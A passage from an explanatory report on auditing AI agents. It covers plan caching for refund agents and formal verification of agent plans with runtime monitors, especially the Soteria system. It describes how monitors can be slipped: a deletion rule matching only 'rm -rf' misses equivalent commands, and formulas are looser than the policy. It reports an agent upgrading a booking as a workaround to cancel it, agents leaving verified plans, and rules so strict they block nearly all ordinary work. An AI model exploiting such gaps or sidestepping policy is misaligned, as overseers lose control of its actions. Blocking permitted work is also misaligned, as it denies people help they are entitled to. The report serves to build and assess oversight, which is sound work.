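3. If the policy allows a refund, pay it. Otherwise, escalate.

A manager can approve the template once and label it version 3. Every trace can then include that version number, so an auditor who has read the template can focus on the arguments and results of each run. If version 3 turns out to be wrong, the shop can look up every customer it affected.

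The template doesn't determine the refund amount, however. Run A refunds 80 dollars and run B refunds 95, though both follow version 3. Agentic Plan Caching deliberately removes numbers from a plan before storing it, and the weaker model fills them in again. When that model did all the planning on the financial questions, 54% of the answers were right, compared with 91% when the large model did it. The weaker model could also skip a step, because it writes each message itself and nothing forces it to follow the template.

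Workflow code can close much of this gap by calculating the payment itself and fixing the order of the steps.

### When the template doesn't fit

One customer with a broken lamp may want a refund, and another may want a replacement. If the small model reduces both requests to "damaged item claim", the cache applies the refund template to both. The second customer gets a refund instead of a new lamp, and the trace shows that the agent followed an approved plan.

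An agent can't reliably choose which stored plan to reuse by comparing the wording of requests. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) gives the example of "check email" and "send email", which have a similarity score of 0.91 but need different tools. Two phrasings of the same request scored only 0.65. Any threshold low enough to match those two phrasings would also treat "check email" and "send email" as the same request.

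Basu also points out that a cache can be perfectly consistent and still unsafe, for example if it treats every refund request as a replacement request.

Even a low error rate matters when a system handles many requests. AgentReuse's reported precision of 99.31% implies that about 17 of its 2,481 matches were false. At that rate, the shop would apply the wrong plan to about 69 of every 10,000 requests that matched a template.

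A template can also match the request and still be out of date. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) points out that a cache that matches only on the request cannot detect a stale answer. The same is true of stale plans. If the shop starts requiring a photo of the damage, customers will word their complaints as before, and the cache will keep returning a template without that step.

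Unusual complaints match no stored plan, so the agent has to make a new one. The cache doesn't help an auditor with these cases, which are often the hardest to judge. Reviewing new templates also takes time. Zhang and colleagues' cache held 46 templates after 100 financial questions. It gained 15 of them in the first 20 questions and only four in the last 20, so the reviewer would have less work as requests began to repeat.

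### How one flaw spreads

Suppose that the policy excludes delivery charges, but an agent that plans each case afresh wrongly refunds them on 10% of damage complaints. Over 1,000 complaints, it overpays about 100 customers. If the shop instead stores the plan from a single run without reviewing it and uses it for all 1,000, there is a 90% chance that it overpays nobody and a 10% chance that the plan includes the delivery charge and the shop overpays everyone.

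The expected number of overpayments is 100 in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 9.5 \quad\text{to}\quad 1000 \times \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 300$$

At 15 dollars each, the worst case with the stored plan costs 15,000 dollars.

The shop can find such a flaw quickly if it checks payments against the policy. Ten randomly chosen runs would include an overpayment about 65% of the time with fresh plans, but always with the flawed template. Comparing the runs only with each other would not expose the flaw, and a manager who reviewed the template might miss it too.

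García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiments show how easily a flawed template can arise. When the model wrote each workflow from a single trace, the alarm workflow solved four of ten new cases and the workflow for removing songs solved two. With three traces, both solved all ten. Every trace came from a successful run, so checking for success would not have prevented the failures. The model treated details of the single example, such as the direction in which an alarm was moved, as part of the procedure. Similarly, a template based on a claim for one cheap lamp might omit the step that sends expensive claims to a manager.

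Some of Xu and colleagues' results may also reflect a shared flaw. On warehouse inspections, the compiled workflow scored 50% with each of three models, while one of those models scored 80% working from the written procedure. A mistake in the workflow could explain the low scores, though Xu and colleagues attribute them to the need for judgement. Their compiler tries to catch mistakes by simulating the written and compiled procedures on the same invented cases and comparing the results. Without its correctness checks, performance dropped by 16 percentage points.

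Another precaution is to refuse to store some plans. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe TraceCompiler, a system that won't produce a workflow if the traces don't establish how an irreversible action should work. For the shop, that would rule out a refund template if the traces left unclear how to set the amount.

### A cache designed for audit

To make its templates useful to an auditor, the shop would need to add several controls:

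| Control | How it would work for refunds |
|---|---|
| Review before storage | A manager approves the template after tests on complaints other than the one it came from |
| Expiry | The approval lapses on a set date, or earlier if the policy, a tool or the model changes |
| A record of each adaptation | The trace includes the template version, the request, the keyword that matched, and the source of every value the model filled in |
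| A rule for misses | The agent can plan afresh but needs approval to pay, and its plan enters the cache only after review |

The system described in *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026), which handles faults in Microsoft's cloud network, comes closest to this. It leaves less to the model as evidence for a plan accumulates. At first, an agent investigates each new kind of fault freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. After at least ten successful runs, at least 90% of them with the same sequence of actions, the plan can become a fixed series of steps in which a model only interprets information. After 50 successful runs in that form, further tests and a human review, it can become pure code. Within eight months, code handled about 45% of all runs.

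Meeting these thresholds is fairly weak evidence of reliability. With 95% confidence, ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%, and 50 such runs rule out only rates above 6%.

The system can also give a plan more freedom again if something goes wrong. When a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, the code could no longer read it. The system went back to having a model interpret the output, then returned to code after a series of clean runs. Only a failure, a safety violation or a failed test triggers this safeguard. The shop's missing photo check might cause none of these, because the refunds would still go through. The shop would therefore also need expiry dates.

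Malik argues that fixed code is easier to verify and audit than an agent's run, but does not report testing this with auditors. Trooskens and colleagues describe an example insurance workflow that records the version of its rules with each decision, which would help an auditor trace the decision to the code. None of these studies measured whether reviewers find more errors, or find them sooner, when an agent reuses stored plans. The shop could test this on a small scale by planting the same flaws, such as an unjustified delivery refund, in some templates and some fresh plans, and counting how many its reviewers catch in each.

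## Can plans written in a formal language be proved to follow the rules?

A program can prove that every path through a formal plan obeys a set of rules, provided someone has translated those rules into formulas and the agent's tools work as described. In tests of Soteria, a system that combines such proofs with a runtime monitor, agents never broke a formal rule. But some of its formulas are looser than the airline policy they translate, so a plan can pass the proof and still break the policy.

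### What a formal language adds to a schema

The shop's template for damaged items ended with an instruction to pay the refund if the policy allows it and otherwise escalate. A schema could put that sentence in a correctly named field, but a program still couldn't determine what counts as the policy allowing a refund. In a formal plan language, the planner must state the condition exactly, for example that the maximum refund returned by `check_policy` is above zero. The language also defines the states the plan can reach and the branches between them.

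A program can then work out everything the plan might lead the agent to do. Testing can't easily do this because the number of paths can double with each yes-or-no branch, so ten branches in a row give up to 1,024 paths. A verifier tracks which facts must be true at each state and checks the rules against those facts, instead of running each path.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. For the refund agent, `issue_refund` might require the fact "policy checked" and produce the fact "customer refunded". An ordinary planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. Basic PDDL handles only facts that are true or false, so it is awkward for sums of money and dates.

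A model checker is a program that tests whether a system follows a rule written in temporal logic, the notation for rules about the order of events. It takes a description of the system's states and transitions, explores the states the system can reach, and looks for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it prints the path as a counterexample.

Developers have also built languages and checkers specifically for agents. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts workflow graphs from four popular agent frameworks and checks them against rules written in its own small language. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a rule about human approval. It checks even a graph with 5,000 nodes in less than a second. However, it can check only workflows that a developer has fixed in advance, and many agents make a new plan for each request.

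### From a written policy to a formal plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a formal plan for each request and tries to prove the plan correct before the agent calls any tool. Part of its evaluation uses the airline tasks in a revised version of *τ-bench*, which come with a policy in ordinary English.

Someone first has to turn that policy into formulas. A language model drafts them from the policy and the descriptions of the tools, and the researchers then check the draft clause by clause. Some of the formulas are tool contracts, which state what a single tool requires and what it guarantees in return. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. The others are policy specifications, which can cover a whole run. For example, the airline's agent may not cancel a reservation if the customer has already flown part of it.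 As a formula, this becomes

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists d \in \text{NoFlown}:\;\; d \prec c \;\wedge\; d.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \;\wedge\; d.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

Before every cancellation $c$, an earlier tool call $d$ must have confirmed that no flights in the same reservation have been flown.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. To keep the example short, He and colleagues reduce the policy to two rules: the customer must not have flown any of the flights, and must have booked within the last 24 hours. The model writes this plan:

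| State | What the agent does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Fetches the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Calculates the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | Compares the hours with 24 | DO_CANCEL if 24 or less, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancels the reservation | DONE |

This structure is a guarded transition system. Each transition between states involves at most one action, and a guard is a condition that determines whether the agent can take a transition. The two guards here are "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours". The plan never checks whether the customer has already flown, but a busy reviewer might well approve it because it looks up the reservation, applies a rule and has a branch for refusals.

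### How the verifier rejects it

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover, and checks three properties.

**Tool contracts.** Every call must meet the tool's requirements. If $\Sigma(s)$ stands for everything the verifier knows at state $s$, $g$ for the guard on the transition, and $P$ for what the tool requires, the verifier must prove

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P$$

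At DO_CANCEL, for example, the known facts are that the lookup returned a reservation and that the booking is at most 24 hours old. These facts must be enough to satisfy the cancellation tool's contract.

**Progress** means that the agent must not get stuck. Every state has to be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard has to be true. This plan passes because every booking is either more than 24 hours old or not. If the guards were "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent with no next step, and the verifier would reject the plan.

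To check policy compliance, the verifier keeps a log for each tool that a rule mentions, recording the order, inputs and results of its calls on every path. On the path to DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no flown check, so the formula is false. The path to NOT_PERMITTED obeys the rule because it contains no cancellation, but the verifier rejects a plan if any path breaks a rule.

The verifier reports which rule failed, and the model repairs the plan by adding a check after the lookup for whether the customer has flown. The formula requires both that the tool be called and that the answer be yes, so the plan also needs a branch that avoids the cancellation if the customer has flown. The shop's firm rule has no such condition.

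Formulas can also restrict where a value comes from. One example formula requires a refund amount to derive from the reservation the agent looked up, and the verifier tracks which tool results went into each variable. This check would catch an invented amount but not a miscalculated one, such as twice the ticket price, because that also derives from the reservation.

Long plans are harder for the model to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, and verifies each one separately. A larger plan can then use a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier considers only the sub-plan's contract.

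The model gets up to eight retries. If it still has no fully verified plan, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules that plan has not been proved to follow.

### What happens when the agent leaves the plan

A proof about a plan doesn't cover a trajectory that departs from it, and agents often depart from their plans. In its normal mode, Soteria shows the agent a flowchart of the remaining steps and shortens it as results come in, but the agent can still call any tool. Before each call, a runtime monitor adds the proposed call to the record of the run and tests the formulas on the actual values. If the agent tries to cancel without checking whether the flight has been flown, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing step. The monitor also checks each result against the tool's contract and ends the run if the result violates it, because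 the proof relied on that contract.

When an action is blocked, the agent can return to the flowchart and look for another route. Agents without such guidance often fail, as they did in *The Verifier Tax* (2026), the source of the low completion rates that Dantas and colleagues report.

The plan also helps enforce rules that require one step to follow another. In file-handling tasks, for example, the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor can't block the omission of a step, but the verifier can reject any plan with a path that lacks it. If the agent then ignores its plan and skips the step, the monitor can discover this only at the end of the run, after the agent has changed the file.

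Operators can also choose a strict mode, which allows only the next steps in a fully verified plan. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel RES123 and look up RES456. In normal mode, the agent can look up RES456 at any time because doing so breaks no rule. In strict mode, if the plan has reached DO_CANCEL, the software blocks the lookup. That would frustrate some customers, but a manager who approved the plan would know every action the agent could take.

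### The results

He and colleagues tested Soteria's normal mode on 207 tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 for a retailer, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and a command line. They compared it with an agent without a guardrail, a language model that judged each call, and two other runtime monitors. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a formal rule. The table compares Soteria's success rate with that of the best alternative for each model:

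| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50% | 60% | 20% | 35% | 2% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 62% | 39% | 46% | 2% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 70% | 32% | 56% | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 88% | 46% | 90% | 12% | 19% |

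The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, and on average Soteria succeeded 1.7 times as often as the best alternative. With Soteria, all four models followed the formal rules on 100% of tasks in all three benchmarks. No alternative exceeded 93% on any benchmark.

As with Agent-C, the 100% follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while checking the results. The success rates are more informative. In the retail tasks, Opus without a guardrail often gathered the information it needed and then gave up. It called the right tool to change an order in only 57% of the tasks that required a change, and handed 23 tasks to a human. With a plan that named the tool and its arguments, it made the change every time.

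Part of the gain comes from the scoring, since a run that completes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure. If we count those runs as successes, Opus completed 30% of the Toolathlon tasks without a guardrail and 19% with Soteria. Many of the violations on these tasks were omissions, such as not reading a file back. An operator who considers those omissions harmless would conclude that Soteria made Opus worse at these tasks.

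### How much of this comes from the proof?

He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4 mini: success | GPT-5.4 mini: obeyed all rules | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: obeyed all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| With verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
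| With the monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Verification without the monitor hardly helped, presumably because the agents were free to ignore the verified plan. The monitor made the largest difference, but the researchers didn't test it with an unverified plan, so the table can't show how much of the final result depends on the proof. An operator with a limited budget would probably do better to build the monitor first. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), simple checks can enforce many of the requirements in agents' policies, for instance by blocking all other tools until the user has logged in.

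The main results also come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4 mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, another monitor, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The difference in obeying the rules was clearer, at 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

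Sub-plans made verification much easier. GPT-5.4 mini produced a fully verified plan 65 out of 68 times with them, compared with 38 out of 60 without them. About half of the 65 passed at the first attempt. Sub-plans also reduced the typical plan from 11 states to eight. Most of the remaining failures were errors in form, which the model could correct, rather than broken rules.

On the airline tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as an agent without a guardrail, because it makes a new plan each time the customer writes. With Opus, the cost rose from about 32 cents to 80 cents per task. Planning typically took between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per message. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria was cheaper than the agent without a guardrail with all four models.

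### Why a high score is not a proof

Soteria's agents write their plans directly in its formal language. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, instead translated existing plans from English. They took the plans from PlanBench, a benchmark that specifies which plans are valid. A language model turned each plan into a Kripke structure, which has a set of states, the possible starting states, the transitions between states, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. The language model also wrote the goal in temporal logic, in the form "eventually, the goal is true". A model checker then determined whether the plan reached its goal.

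With GPT-5 as the translator, the system sorted valid from invalid plans with an F1 score of 96.3%. That score excludes the 6.9% of cases in which the model checker couldn't process the translation. If we count those as failures, the system classified about 89% of all plans correctly. With GPT-4o, the F1 score was 51.5%, and more than a third of cases were unusable.

An F1 score measures how often the verdicts match the right answers across many plans, whereas a proof should establish whether the particular plan being audited follows the rules. The model checker's proof covers only the Kripke structure it receives. If the language model's translation omits a step or misstates the goal, the proof applies to a different plan. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. About one in 180 of the plans that the system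 declared valid was invalid, and an auditor could not identify those plans from the proofs.

In this test, the formal step also made the verdicts less accurate. When GPT-5 judged each plan directly, its F1 was 99.65% and it took about a third of the time. A formal translation still has an advantage, because a person can inspect the structure and the goal for mistakes. An operator who never inspects them is still relying on unchecked output from the same model.

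The test also covered only whether a plan reaches its goal. A refund plan that pays the customer without checking the policy would pass.

### When the formula and the policy differ

Soteria avoids translating each plan from English, but it still depends on a translation of the rules. The published formulas for the airline differ from the written policy in several places:

| Written policy | Formal rule | What the rule lets through |
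|---|---|---|
| An insured customer can cancel for a reason that the insurance covers, namely health or weather | The reservation includes insurance | An insured customer cancels after a change of plans |
| Compensation is 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 dollars for a delayed one | The amount is 100 or 50 dollars per passenger, and the flight is cancelled or delayed | The agent pays 100 dollars per passenger for a delay |
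| Basic economy customers can change cabin but not flights | The fare isn't basic economy, or the cabin changes | A basic economy customer changes flights and cabin together |
| The customer must explicitly confirm any change to a booking | None | The agent changes a booking without asking |

The booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules itself, so neither the proof nor the tool would stop the first mistake. One of the paper's example plans checks whether an insured customer is cancelling for health or weather reasons. But the formula doesn't require this check, so a plan without it would also pass.

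Formulas can also be stricter than the policy. The airline's policy forbids the agent to cancel a partly flown reservation but doesn't say how the agent should check whether any flights have been flown. The formula requires a call to a particular tool, so an agent that read the flight dates in the reservation instead would break the formula without breaking the policy. Another formula requires a check for flown flights before the agent transfers a customer whose reservation it has looked up, which the written policy doesn't mention. Some of the other systems' violations may therefore be harmless.

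People may also disagree about what the policy means, and a proof can't settle what the airline intended. In one task, an agent without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class so that it could cancel it, which He and colleagues call a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But the text allows customers to change cabin and to cancel business flights, and the benchmark gave the agent full credit. Task writers make mistakes too, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the benchmark's first version, including contradictions with the policy.

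### Can software check the translation?

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a language model translating a policy may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text, or misstate a condition. Software can detect some of these errors, such as contradictory rules. It has more trouble detecting a formula that is consistent but wrong.

Older models often wrote such formulas. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but captured the intended task only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models probably do better, but their remaining errors are hard to detect. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a check that translates each formal rule back into English and compares it with the original. The check found 26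 of 31 errors. In the five it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording, like the airline rule that lost the reason for cancelling.

When the same model writes a checker and its tests, the tests may miss the checker's mistakes. In *VerifierBench* (2026), some model-written checkers rejected a lookup that the rules allowed, and the model's tests for those checkers didn't cover that lookup.

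A translation can also cover more of the policy but become unusable because it blocks ordinary work. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) started from 88 written rules for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of them by hand. The new system generated formal rules for more of the policy, but these blocked 85 of 86 runs in which an agent tried to change a record during ordinary tasks, even with the earlier guardrails in place. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation first. The study measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether agents could still do their work.

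An auditor should therefore audit the formulas themselves. He and colleagues needed only a few hours to produce them for each benchmark, and an operator can use them for every later request, so it would be worth spending more time on cases designed to expose a lost condition, such as an insured customer who has simply changed plans.

### What the proof takes for granted

The verifier's only information about the tools is their contracts. If the airline's flight records are a few hours out of date, a customer who landed this morning may wrongly pass the flown check. The plan is still proved, but the cancellation is wrong. The monitor would detect a result that contradicted the contract, but it can't distinguish a false pass from a correct one.

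Plans can also include steps in which a language model makes a judgement, and the proof assumes that the model's answer meets a stated condition. In one example, a model selects flights for a customer, and the software checks that the list contains at least one flight and that every flight on it has enough seats. The proof does not cover whether the flights suit the customer. If the shop used such a step to decide whether a photo shows a broken lamp, the proof would guarantee only that the agent followed the right branch for the model's answer.

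Soteria's prover has ten seconds for each state and may fail to prove a correct plan. Soteria also rejects plans that loop back to an earlier state. A coding agent usually edits a program, runs the tests and repeats this until they pass, and the number of rounds isn't known in advance. Dantas and colleagues report that the verified systems in their review handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that none of the studies applied model checking to coding tasks with hundreds of actions.

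### Tasks that are too open-ended to specify

Formal plans suit work with a known procedure and tools that each do one thing, such as processing a refund or a cancellation. They also suit many steps in banking and IT support, as long as someone can say in advance what a correct run must include.

Even in customer service, these methods can't check every part of the policy. The airline tells its agent not to give subjective recommendations, but Soteria can't check this rule because its formulas cover only tool calls, and a recommendation appears only in the conversation. Cedar, the rule language that Mondl and colleagues used, has the same limit. It also stores nothing between calls, so it can't enforce an order of steps by itself.

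General-purpose tools are harder to write rules for. Soteria's command-line rules forbid destructive deletion, but the formula only matches certain strings, such as `rm -rf`. It misses `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing. An agent could also write a short program that deletes the files. To prevent this, the operator would have to restrict what the command line can reach, for example with a sandbox, instead of trying to list every dangerous command.

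Research and investigation are even harder, because part of the job is deciding what to do next. An operator could prove that a research agent never sends data outside the company, but couldn't write a formula that defines a sensible choice of experiment.

### Different plans under the same rules

Where the rules are adequate, a proof makes much of the variation between plans harmless. One run might check whether the customer has flown and then work out the age of the booking, while another might do these steps in the opposite order. The verifier accepts both, so an auditor doesn't have to decide which is normal. Across the five repeated airline tests, Soteria's success rate had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, but there were no violations in any of them. Without a guardrail, the same model averaged about 31 violations per test.

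The auditor would need each run's plan, the version of the formulas used, the verifier's result and the monitor's decisions. With these, a program can confirm that the agent obeyed the formal rules in every run, even if the plans differed.

Some variation within the rules still matters. Under the published formulas, two passengers on the same delayed flight could receive 50 and 100 dollars, and both runs would pass. An auditor could find this by comparing runs, but the airline could prevent it by tying the payment to the flight's status, so only one amount is allowed.
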